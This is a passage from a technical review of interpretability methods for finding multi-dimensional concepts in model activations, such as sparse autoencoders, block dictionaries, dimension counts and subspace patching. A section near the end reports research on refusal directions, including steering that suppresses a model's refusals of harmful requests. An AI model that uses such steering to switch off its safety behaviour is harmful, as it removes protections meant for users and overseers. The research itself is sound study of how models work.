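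This score was highest with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with many more, several redundant features were active at each point. But four active features are too few to capture four shapes fully. The shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten active features. In a separate analysis, the features belonging to each shape formed the clearest groups when 8 to 16 could be active, which is closer to this estimate.

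Bhalla and colleagues then studied nine concepts in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, including weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. They trained five kinds of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, on activations from layer 19. Averaged across concepts and SAEs, adding features kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number that capture would require. They concluded that current SAEs dilute these encodings.

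Years are an example of dilution. Llama represents them along a helix. In most of the SAEs, some features depended on the last digit of the year, so they were active every ten years. Others depended on the decade. A researcher might label one feature "years ending in 7" and another "the 1980s". Both labels could be accurate, but neither would indicate that the features belong to the same curve.

SAEs also differ in how they split the same encoding. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between the individual features of different SAEs, but strong agreement when they compared the features' combined activity on a particular concept. This suggests that groups of features are a better unit of analysis than single features.

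### Regrouping features by when they are active

To use groups of features, researchers need to know which features belong together. The weekday ring in GPT-2 was found by grouping features that point in similar directions. This method can fail because features that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and features on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active.

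For each activation, they set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

The number hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active overall. Given the state of all the other features, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Conditioning on the other features removes indirect links. If features A and B are both active mainly when C is, they will correlate, but their couplings to C can account for this correlation, leaving the coupling between A and B near zero.

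The couplings within a group should be mostly positive under capture, because its features are active together, and mostly negative under shattering, because its features are active at different times. Under dilution, they should be mixed. A clustering algorithm searches for groups of features with strong positive or negative couplings. The researchers then check that each group's activity varies in only a few dimensions.

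In a comparison of five measures on nine features from Llama, three each for weekdays, colours and temperature, Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly. So did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Similarity of direction didn't separate them. Nine features are too few to rank the methods, but the simpler measure's success suggests trying it first, especially since a full Ising model of 32,768 features has about 537 million couplings.

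When the researchers applied the method to a whole dictionary, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for that encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But the researchers had mapped nine concepts with labelled data and show only three of them among the groups the method recovered, so it's unclear how many concepts it would miss.

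The method is likely to miss rare concepts. Suppose that two unrelated features are each active on one token in 100,000. They would be active together by chance only once in ten billion tokens, so finding no overlap in a sample of 500 million is no evidence that two such rare features exclude each other. The method therefore has little chance of identifying rare features that are pieces of the same ring.

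### Learning blocks instead of directions

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of regrouping "possible but unreliable", because it depends on how training happened to split the encoding. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, try to prevent the split by training a dictionary of blocks, each of which is a small set of directions. Their block-sparse featurizer processes an activation in four steps:

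1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds constants, producing G × b numbers.
2. It divides these numbers into G blocks of b numbers each. Every number has its own direction in the dictionary.
3. It calculates the length, or norm, of each block, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
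4. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation.

Training minimises the reconstruction error. The numbers in a block can be negative, and a block counts the same towards the sparsity limit whether it uses one of them or several. With b = 1, each block is a single direction, and the method becomes a TopK SAE that allows negative strengths.

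One block of two perpendicular directions can represent the whole weekday ring, and a third direction in the same plane would not improve the representation. Monday is (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43). Each has a norm of 1, so the block is equally active for every day. The norm shows that a weekday is present, and the two coordinates show which one.

The axes within a block are arbitrary, because rotating the directions and the numbers together gives the same reconstruction. Researchers therefore apply principal component analysis to the block's outputs and look at the layout as a whole, rather than interpreting the numbers one at a time.

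Fel and colleagues tested three versions of this design. The first learns the encoder and decoder separately. The second, the Grassmannian version, keeps the directions in each block perpendicular and uses those same directions to encode and decode. The third penalises the norms of the blocks instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

### How blocks compare with SAEs

On artificial activations made from known shapes, a single block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variation in a shape's contribution, depending on the version, compared with a best possible result of about 99%. A TopK SAE reconstructed about 53%, even though the researchers let it use as many features for each shape as the shape has dimensions. This measures how widely the SAE spread each shape across its dictionary, and other features may still contain the rest of the information.

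The test also favours blocks, because its activations are sums of a few low-dimensional shapes, as the method assumes. Real activations may not be.

Fel and colleagues next examined InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves. Each of these neurons, and each SAE feature for curves, responds to a narrow range of orientations, but one block responded to all orientations. As a curve rotated through a full turn, 59% of the variation in the block's output completed one cycle, 18% completed two and 12% completed three. The two-cycle part is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation. When the researchers replaced everything except the one-cycle part with random noise, the two-cycle and three-cycle parts fell to 0.04% each, so they probably come from the network itself.

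The main comparison used DINOv3, a recent image model trained without labels. For each of 1,000 image categories, the researchers looked for the single block or SAE feature that best detected it. Blocks did better at every sparsity level, and larger blocks had a bigger advantage. Part of this advantage is probably because the researchers used the category labels to fit the best direction within each block, whereas an SAE feature has only one direction.

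The blocks were also active over more coherent regions of an image. With 64 active four-dimensional blocks, the maps of where each block was active were about five times smoother than those for an SAE.

Another comparison counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks have an advantage because specifying one block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while specifying three separate features out of 3,000 takes about 32. The Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size tested, and its descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Blocks did not always help the version with a separate encoder, whose best block size was one, two or three.

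The most convincing result on DINOv3 comes from a lighting experiment. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks whose output varied with the sun's position. One block tracked the brightness of the scene and another tracked the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. The norm of the brightness block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. The researchers trained the dictionary without labels but needed the sun's known positions to identify these two blocks.

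### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is a poor fit for language and video, where encodings may have a different structure. Dalili and Mahdavi tested a similar design on language models, with encouraging results. Their subspace-aware autoencoder also keeps the groups of directions with the largest norms. It adds a nuclear norm penalty, which encourages each group to use fewer dimensions than it has.

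The GPT-2 experiment used 4,096 trained groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. The comparison SAEs had the same total number of directions, 24,576, and the same number of active values, 120. The tests covered ten families of concepts, including weekdays, months, colours and countries.

| | Subspace-aware autoencoder | Best SAE on each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
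| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

To predict which weekday was present, for example, the researchers chose the group that best detected weekdays in general and trained a linear classifier on its six values. For an SAE, they chose up to six features in the same way. This may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, because a feature that responds only to Mondays detects weekdays in general poorly but is very useful for telling the days apart.

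*Absorption* happens when a concept's main features are weak or inactive on some examples because other features have partly replaced them. Keeping a family together in one group should reduce absorption, and the width of the group seems to matter. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate.

The groups reconstruct activations less well than the best SAE, losing 1.3% of the language model's performance compared with 0.3%. They are also harder to describe in words, perhaps because each covers several related values. A group can contain several concepts. For example, one GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind in a different region of the group's subspace.

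The width of a group is also a poor guide to the dimension of a concept. In artificial data, the nuclear norm reduced the effective dimension of groups for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the true value of 1.

Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the best solution for their training objective puts a concept in a single group, but only for the case where one concept is present at a time and its values are spread evenly over a sphere. In real language models, many concepts are present together, so their experiments are better evidence about these models than the theorem is.

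### Assigning each activation to a region

Block methods treat an activation as a sum of several concepts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the activation space into regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a small set of directions Wₖ, and an activation in that region has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

The centre gives the general topic, and the coordinates z describe how the activation differs from the centre. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region is centred on the word "National". Its directions distinguish uses of the word, including those for sports leagues and government committees.

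Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on 100 million activations from Llama and from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They placed the centres by clustering a sample of activations, then adjusted the centres and directions together to make the data as probable as possible under the model.

Judges rated 96% of an average reconstruction as interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. But the method describes an activation with only two parts, a centre and an offset, while an SAE uses many. The judges also used different criteria for the two methods, checking an activation's offset against those of its neighbours, but each SAE feature against an existing written description.

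A concept can also be split across several regions. For each of 670 regions in the models with 8,000 regions, the researchers checked whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Emotions, for example, spanned several neighbouring regions, including one for happiness and another for surprise. Someone looking for emotions would have to combine these regions, much as they would with SAE features.

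Combinations of concepts are a bigger problem. Suppose an activation encodes both a weekday and whether a review is positive. Representing the activation as a sum takes one part for the weekday and another for the sentiment. If each region stood for a single combination, seven weekdays and two sentiments would require 14 regions. Directions within a region can capture some of this variation, but they would have to encode the weekday again in every region where weekdays occur.

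Fel and colleagues tested the region method on known shapes, and it recovered only 38% of the variation in each shape. When they kept the directions it had learned but added several regions' contributions together, this recovered 88%. The method had found useful subspaces, but its rule for combining them was poorly suited to activations that are sums of several contributions.

An older method from computer vision has the same limitation, because it assigns each part of an image to only one subspace. Fel and colleagues credit this method, by Vielhaben and colleagues (2023), as the first in interpretability to treat a concept as truly multi-dimensional. Methods for clustering data into subspaces typically reconstruct each point from a few others, which they assume lie in the same subspace, and then group the points that help reconstruct one another. If every activation is a sum of vectors from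 several subspaces, these groups no longer show which points share a subspace.

Shafran and colleagues cite another method, by Huang and Hahn (2025), that learns to partition activation space itself into several subspaces. An activation can have a component in every subspace, so this method can handle sums. But if the subspaces don't overlap, their dimensions can't add up to more than the activation has. A 4,096-dimensional activation can contain at most 2,048 separate planes, so in a model that uses superposition, several concepts would have to share a subspace.

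### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping SAE features | Features of one concept are active together, or exclude each other, more than chance predicts | Statistics on every pair of features | Rare concepts and heavily diluted ones |
| Block-sparse featurizer | An activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional parts | Training a new dictionary and choosing the block size | Concepts too large for one block |
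| Subspace-aware autoencoder | The same, but groups can use fewer dimensions than they have | A new dictionary and less accurate reconstruction | Boundaries between concepts that share a group |
| Local regions | Each activation belongs mainly to one region | About 1.4 billion parameters for 32,000 regions in Llama 3.1 8B | Concepts that combine freely with many others |
| Partition into subspaces | One division of the space suits all concepts | Limited room for separate subspaces | Concepts in overlapping subspaces |
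| Clustering into subspaces | Each activation lies in one subspace | Comparisons between large numbers of activations | Concepts that are present together |

Researchers who already have labelled examples are usually better off starting with a probe. Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionaries needed activations from 300 million tokens. Collecting the activations takes most of the time; for Mistral 7B, running the language model took about 25 times as long as training the autoencoder on its activations. Researchers who already have a suitable SAE can avoid this step by regrouping its features.

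A probe is also better suited to rare concepts. A dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations, so it is unlikely to learn a block for a concept that hardly affects the average error. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about 300 times in a training set of 300 million tokens. A researcher who collected 300 labelled examples could train a simple probe on them.

An unlabelled search is more useful when the labels are incomplete or the concept is unknown. For example, a researcher may know which sentences mention a time but not whether the model arranges times by hour, day or season. A block that responds to all of these sentences can show the arrangement. It also provides a candidate subspace that the labels didn't shape. The researcher can then use labelled examples to measure the subspace's retention and leakage, as for one found with a classifier.

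A dictionary may offer no advantage for reading a known concept. On DINOv3, linear probes trained on SAE or block outputs classified images better than probes trained on the original activations, but did no better at outlining objects or estimating depth.

Some encodings would be hard to identify with any of these methods. In BlueDot's puzzle, texts that mention a country lie near the centre of a plane and the other texts lie further out. A block-sparse featurizer might find this plane, but the block's norm would be smallest on the texts that mention a country, and the block might not activate on them at all. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activated the block most strongly would see texts about food or with a particular sentiment, and could easily overlook the country concept.

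## Deciding how many dimensions a concept occupies

A plane found by a search might encode one concept that needs both dimensions, like the weekday, or two one-dimensional concepts that the search happened to put together. Researchers can tell these cases apart by looking at how the activations are distributed within the plane. They also count dimensions by measuring how far the activations spread along each axis, how many directions a probe needs to detect the concept, or how many it takes to control the model's behaviour. These methods measure different things, so their counts often disagree.

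### One concept or several

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional encoding reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- *Independent parts*: knowing a tells us nothing about b, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
- *Parts that never occur together*: for some share of the examples, b is exactly zero, and these examples don't overlap with the rest. Engels and colleagues call this a mixture.

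The probabilities cover only inputs on which the concept is active. If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the encoding is irreducible.

A cloud of points with a normal (Gaussian) distribution is reducible. Its two coordinates may correlate if it is stretched at an angle, but rotating the axes to line up with its long and short sides makes them independent. Latitude and longitude also have independent parts. Every place has both, but one tells us little about the other. (For real places this is only roughly true. At the longitudes of the mid-Pacific, most latitudes have no towns.)

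Dog breeds are an example of parts that never occur together. Suppose a model represents seven breeds with a one-hot encoding, in which each breed has its own axis, set to 1 when that breed is present and 0 otherwise. The beagle axis is 0 for every other breed, so we can separate it from the rest. Repeating this for the other breeds gives seven one-dimensional concepts.

A ring meets neither condition. Every point on a ring of radius 1 satisfies x² + y² = 1, so the coordinates depend on each other. If x is 1, y must be 0, and if x is 0, y must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because the ring looks the same from every angle. No straight line contains more than two points of the ring, so no share of the examples has one coordinate switched off.

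The definition gives odd results for concepts with few values. If the four seasons are equally common and evenly spaced around a ring, rotating the axes by 45 degrees can put them at the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. One coordinate then separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, and the other separates spring and summer from autumn and winter. All four combinations are equally likely, so the coordinates are independent and the ring counts as reducible, even though it keeps the seasons in order. The result also depends on how the data are distributed, so a concept that needs two dimensions would count as reducible if its values happened to follow a normal distribution.

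### Scoring how reducible an encoding is

Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned the conditions into two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations,

where f is the list of numbers that gives the concept's value. An index of zero means that the parts are independent. The mixture index is

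M(f) = the highest value, over all v and c, of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

In a plane, v·f + c = 0 is a straight line, and |v·f + c| is proportional to a point's distance from it. The square root gives the typical size of |v·f + c|. The index is therefore the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around any one line. The band extends ε times the typical distance on each side of the line, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1.

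For idealised layouts, the index can be worked out by hand:

| Layout | Independent parts? | Mixture index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | Yes | 8% | Reducible |
| Latitude and longitude, spread evenly over a rectangle | Yes | 11% | Reducible |
| Continuous ring | No | 22% | Irreducible |
| Seven weekdays at exact points on a ring | No | 29% | Nearly irreducible |
| Seven equally common dog breeds, one-hot | No | 86% | Reducible |

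The weekdays score 29% because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the examples. Taken literally, the second condition would therefore count even this ring as a mixture, which is a good reason to prefer a graded score. Both indices are necessary because the Gaussian cloud looks less like a mixture than anything else in the table, yet its separability index is zero.

To calculate the separability index for a plane of activations, Engels and colleagues rotate the points through 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and estimate how much knowing a point's row helps predict its column. They use gradient descent to find the best band for the mixture index. Both procedures work only in two dimensions, so they have to examine encodings with more dimensions one plane at a time.

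### How the rings came to light

Engels and colleagues applied the scores to layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using an SAE with about 25,000 dictionary features. The pipeline has three steps:

1. Sort the dictionary features into 1,000 clusters according to the angles between their directions.
2. For each cluster, reconstruct the activations from that cluster's features alone, leaving out activations on which none of them is active.
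3. Find the principal components of these reconstructions and compute both indices in up to four planes: components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Average each index over the planes and rank the clusters by S × (1 − M).

The researchers had already found the rings by eye in plots of about 500 clusters. One cluster had the weekdays in order around a circle, another had the months, and a third had the years of the twentieth century. The automatic score then ranked these clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, so inspecting only the top 30 would have turned up all three. However, the ranking depends on how the indices are combined. When the researchers ranked the clusters on each index separately and used the better of the two positions, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

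The rings usually appeared in components 2 and 3. The first component measured how strongly the concept was present, and the ring widened as that strength increased, so the overall shape was closer to a cone. The weekday therefore takes two dimensions if we count only which day it is, and three if we include its strength. Averaging over four planes may lower the score of a cluster whose ring appears in only one of them.

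In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues sorted 65,536 features into about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000 of them. They again found encodings of the weekdays, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and of the months, with "winter" between December and January. They found no other encodings that were both interesting and clearly irreducible.

They were unsure why they had found so few. They might have failed to recognise some high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional concepts might need more than two dimensions, the clustering might be too weak, or there might not be many to find. Weak clustering is probably part of the reason, because similarity of direction also failed to separate concepts in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison.

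Larger variation from other quantities can also hide a ring. When Mistral computes which day comes two days after Monday, the activation just before the answer reflects the starting day and the number of days as well as the answer. The top principal components showed no ring for the answer. Engels and colleagues then used regression to subtract what the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately, and the answers formed a clear ring in the top two components of what was left. This method needed labels for all three quantities, so an unlabelled search could easily have missed the ring.

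### Three other ways to count

**Stable rank** measures how evenly activations spread over the axes of a subspace. Put the positions of many activations within the subspace into a matrix, with one row per activation and one column per coordinate. If its singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

Each squared singular value is the sum of the points' squared coordinates along one axis, and the stable rank is the sum of these values divided by the largest. It is 2 for points spread equally over two axes, but only 1.1 if one axis's value is ten times the other's.

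The stable rank can miss dimensions that are weak but real. In the InceptionV1 block for curves, the three main components held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. Each component spans a plane, so together they occupy six dimensions, but the stable rank is only about 3.4 if each plane's share is split evenly between its two axes. A count of one is also correct, because the orientation of a curve is a single angle and the encoding is therefore a one-dimensional manifold.

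A probe curve shows how a probe's score changes as it receives more directions. The concept's dimension is the number of directions at which the score stops improving. This number depends on which directions the probe receives first. In BlueDot's puzzle, a probe needed about twelve principal components to read "country" well, but only two dimensions of a projection fitted to the labels. The number also depends on the type of probe. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept reads the activation along a single direction, however the concept is encoded. If it can learn that direction from the whole activation, the count will always be one.

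*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines **steering dimensionality** as the smallest number t for which changes within a t-dimensional subspace can reliably both induce and suppress a behaviour. Adding dimensions should improve control in both directions up to t and make little difference beyond it. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent and changed in the intended way. Without the coherence requirement, a subspace could score well simply because interfering with it damages the model.

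Engels and colleagues considered a similar definition based on the smallest subspace where copying the activations from one prompt's run into another's always transfers the answer too. They preferred the statistical definition because it doesn't require a particular set of prompts, so it can guide a search for unknown concepts.

An experiment can show that one direction is not enough to represent a concept without showing how many are needed. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected some concepts often and others rarely, and the researchers found the direction along which the two groups differed most on average. For the concepts it usually detected, replacing the component along this direction with one from the other group reduced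 detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except that component reduced detection almost as much, to 44.4%, so this direction carries only part of the signal.

| Count | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | Whether the encoding splits into simpler parts | Which values and combinations are common in the data |
| Stable rank | How evenly activations spread over the axes | One strong axis can hide several weak ones |
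| Probe curve | How many directions it takes to read the concept | The order of the directions and the type of probe |
| Steering dimensionality | How many directions it takes to control a behaviour | Badly chosen directions, or damage to other abilities |

### What the counts give for real concepts

There is some theoretical reason to expect small numbers. Engels and colleagues proved that a space of d dimensions has room for at least

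(1/m) · e^(C·d·δ²/m²)

nearly perpendicular subspaces of up to m dimensions each, where δ is the overlap allowed between them and C is a constant. The exponent shrinks with the square of m, so moving from single directions to three-dimensional subspaces cuts it to a ninth. If this bound is close to the true limit, a network that has to store many concepts can't afford many dimensions for each. But the upper bound that they proved is far higher, so extra dimensions may be much cheaper than this suggests.

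Results from the image model DINOv3 fit this expectation. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of blocks on its activations and varied the number of dimensions available to each block. The average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions. They suggest this low rank may reflect the visual and spatial tasks the model's representations serve, so it may not hold for language models. The figure is also an average over blocks, and a block may use more dimensions than the concept it represents, as Dalili and Mahdavi's groups did.

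A word is concrete if it denotes something we can see or touch. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) looked for a direction that encodes concreteness in four language models. Using 25,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they calculated the difference at every layer between the mean activations for sentences with very concrete nouns and those for sentences with very abstract ones. They then extracted the main direction shared by all the layers. From the middle layers onwards, this single direction distinguished literal from figurative uses of the same noun, such as "a broken window" and "a window of opportunity", with an AUC of about 0.90.

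One direction is therefore enough to distinguish the two uses fairly well, but this doesn't show that concreteness occupies only one dimension. The method computed a single difference of means for each layer, so it could not have revealed a second dimension within a layer. The activations also came from the end of a prompt to rate the noun's concreteness from 1 to 5, so they may line up along one direction partly because the model is about to produce a single number.

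Another of Ghosh and Jiang's tests avoids the second problem by using the activation of the noun itself. On six data sets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy, the single direction had AUCs between 0.602 and 0.957 in Llama. Classifiers trained separately on each data set with the full activation had AUCs between 0.626 and 0.992. The single direction's margin above chance (0.5) was between 77% and 96% of the full classifier's. This share was lowest for location metonymy, where a place name stands for something associated with the place. The full classifier may be using other dimensions of concreteness there, or cues unrelated to concreteness.

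**Truth.** Bürger and colleagues (2024) reported that language models encode the truth of a statement in two dimensions. In simplified form, their account is

activation = average + t·g + t·s·h,

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and g and h are two directions. True and false affirmative statements then differ along g + h, but true and false negated statements differ along g − h. If g and h are perpendicular and equally long, so are g + h and g − h, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements will be no better than guessing on negated ones.

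The number of dimensions truth occupies here depends on the purpose. The direction g is enough to read truth from both affirmative and negated statements, but researchers have to remove the whole plane to erase truth from both. However, the plane doesn't hold an irreducible two-dimensional concept by Engels and colleagues' definition. Each statement is either affirmative or negated, so the encoding splits into the truth of affirmative statements and the truth of negated ones, which never occur together.

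**Language identity.** The counts vary most for the language in which a text is written. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) studied several models and found that languages of one family, such as the Germanic languages, lie roughly at the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. Dog breeds encoded as one-hot vectors have the same layout. If this layout holds for languages in general, language identity is more like many one-dimensional concepts that rarely occur together than one large concept, and the number of dimensions should grow with the number of languages.

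The number of dimensions a concept needs need not grow quickly with the number of values it can take. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that 30 extra dimensions are enough to give each of 7,000 languages its own offset. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Under their construction, a sentence stays closer to its translations than to sentences with other meanings, and the distances between meanings have the same order in every language. The offsets all point in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.9 and 0.99.

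The small models that Bafna and colleagues trained were much less economical. They measured the differences between the activations of translated sentences in four-layer networks trained on up to 100 languages. As the number of languages increased, the effective dimension of these differences rose to as much as half of the whole space. Their measure was a participation ratio,

(s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …),

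where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values. This formula is very sensitive to weak axes. Suppose that a cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along each of 99 others. Its stable rank is 2.0. A participation ratio calculated from the squared singular values, which is the more common version, is 3.9. The version that Bafna and colleagues used gives 60. Translations also differ in wording, which could add a little variation along many axes. The figure of one half shows that the differences between translations extend in many directions, but not that a model needs half its space to encode which language it is reading.

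Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) studied eleven languages in four larger models of seven to nine billion parameters. Ten directions are enough to contain the differences between the mean activations of eleven languages, but at the layers where ten directions did worst, they captured only 24% to 46% of the squared length of the differences between activations for translations of school mathematics problems. In one layer of Qwen2.5, tested on harder problems, ten directions captured 47.9% and 100 captured 74.0%, compared with 2.8% for 100 random directions.

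Some of this variation isn't specific to language. In two of the four models, ten principal components found without language labels captured slightly more of it than the ten directions based on class means. Directions with little variation can also carry information about the language. After Punglia and colleagues projected out the subspaces, a newly trained linear probe still identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy.

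These results give no clear point at which to stop adding dimensions. Reporting how much each additional direction captures, and how well the language can still be decoded from the remaining directions, would be more informative than giving a single number of dimensions.

### How many dimensions does refusal take?

Researchers disagree most openly about how many dimensions refusal occupies. Earlier work found a single direction that controls whether a model declines harmful requests. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent directions and multi-dimensional "concept cones". A cone contains every weighted sum of a few directions with no negative weights. A cone is a more natural shape than a subspace for a behaviour that is either present or absent, because a subspace also contains the opposite of each direction, which we would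 expect to have the opposite effect.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In the language model Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to the directions for missing information or abilities.

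Despite these differences, steering along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. But the model refused in different ways depending on the direction, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting the question.

A simple calculation shows how directions that differ this much can have such similar effects. Suppose every pair of the eleven had a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. They would span eleven dimensions, but each would have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with their average, so a step along any of them would mostly be a step along that average. The stable rank of the set would be only 1.8. The real directions are less regular, but eleven distinct directions can still provide roughly one dimension of control.

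The shared direction is only part of the encoding, however. Joad and colleagues found that the direction for safety refusals only partly accounted for refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests. Using SAEs, they also found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a topic or style. It is therefore more plausible that a single dimension encodes whether a model refuses than that it encodes why or how.

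Wang and colleagues' results also depend on the kind of refusal. They tested subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that result from safety training, one dimension was enough in both models. Three different ways of choosing the direction worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama, so the direction need not be unique even when one dimension is enough.

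To study refusals in general, Wang and colleagues used models told to decline every request, including harmless ones. None of their subspaces reliably controlled this behaviour, and the subspaces for safety refusals had little effect on it. They conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry and needs substantially more dimensions.

One possible explanation is that general refusal needs more than five dimensions, but the experiment doesn't establish this. In Llama, the ability to cause refusals largely levelled off after three dimensions, while the ability to suppress them remained poor at every size. In Qwen, interfering with the larger subspaces made the responses less coherent. Both results could also occur if the method chose the wrong directions, or if no linear subspace controls the behaviour. To show that general refusal takes, say, eight dimensions, researchers would need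 to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls it and show that smaller ones fail.

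## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

Steering a model through a subspace shows that changes there can affect its output, but not that the model normally relies on the subspace. To test whether it does, researchers replace the subspace's value on one input with its value on another and check whether the output changes as expected if the model uses the subspace. These tests suggest that language models use the weekday ring to identify a day, but that at least one model does calendar arithmetic without the ring.

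### Swapping one component

Suppose that a model reads "What day is two days after Monday?" and we think that a plane in its activations holds the starting day. We run the model on a second question, "What day is three days after Friday?", and copy the contents of the plane from the second run into the first:

h_new = h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

Here h and h′ are the activations from the first and second questions, respectively, at the same layer and token. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, so RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the plane. The model then continues from h_new. Researchers call this subspace patching.

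If the plane holds the starting day and the model uses it, the output should change to Sunday, which is two days after Friday. If the plane instead holds the answer, the output should change to Monday, the answer to the second question. If the model doesn't use the plane, the output should still be Wednesday.

The formula leaves everything outside the plane unchanged, which can hide a real effect. Suppose the model stores the starting day in two planes, and each gives two points to the answer it implies. Swapping one plane leaves Wednesday and Sunday tied at two points each. We can break the tie by replacing the rest of the activation with its average over all starting days. The second plane then gives every answer 0.29 points, so Sunday scores highest. But averaging also removes anything else the model recorded at that token, so it tests whether the plane is enough by itself, not whether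 the model depends on it.

For comparison, replacing the whole activation shows how much effect a swap at that layer and token can have. Swapping a random subspace of the same size shows whether the choice of subspace matters, but this test is easy to pass when the subspace is small. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.05% of the squared length of the difference between two activations, so swapping it will rarely change an answer. A stricter control moves the activation in a random direction by the same distance as the real swap.

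### Moving the starting day round the ring

Engels and colleagues tested the rings with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every starting day with steps of one to seven days, and every starting month with steps of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
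| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

Both rings can be read from GPT-2's activations, but the model did no better than guessing on these tasks, so the tasks give no evidence that it uses the rings.

For the other two models, the researchers fitted a circular probe at the token that names the starting day. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these five numbers to a circle. If α is the starting day, numbered from 0 to 6, the map should give

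circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).

For months, 12 replaces 7. To move a prompt to a new starting day α′, they replaced its activation with

x_new = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄).

Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, W extracts the five components, P is the fitted map, and P⁺ converts a position on the circle back into five components. The new activation is the average activation shifted to the chosen day. It uses only the new day's label, not anything from a run on that day, so it contains no other information about the new prompt.

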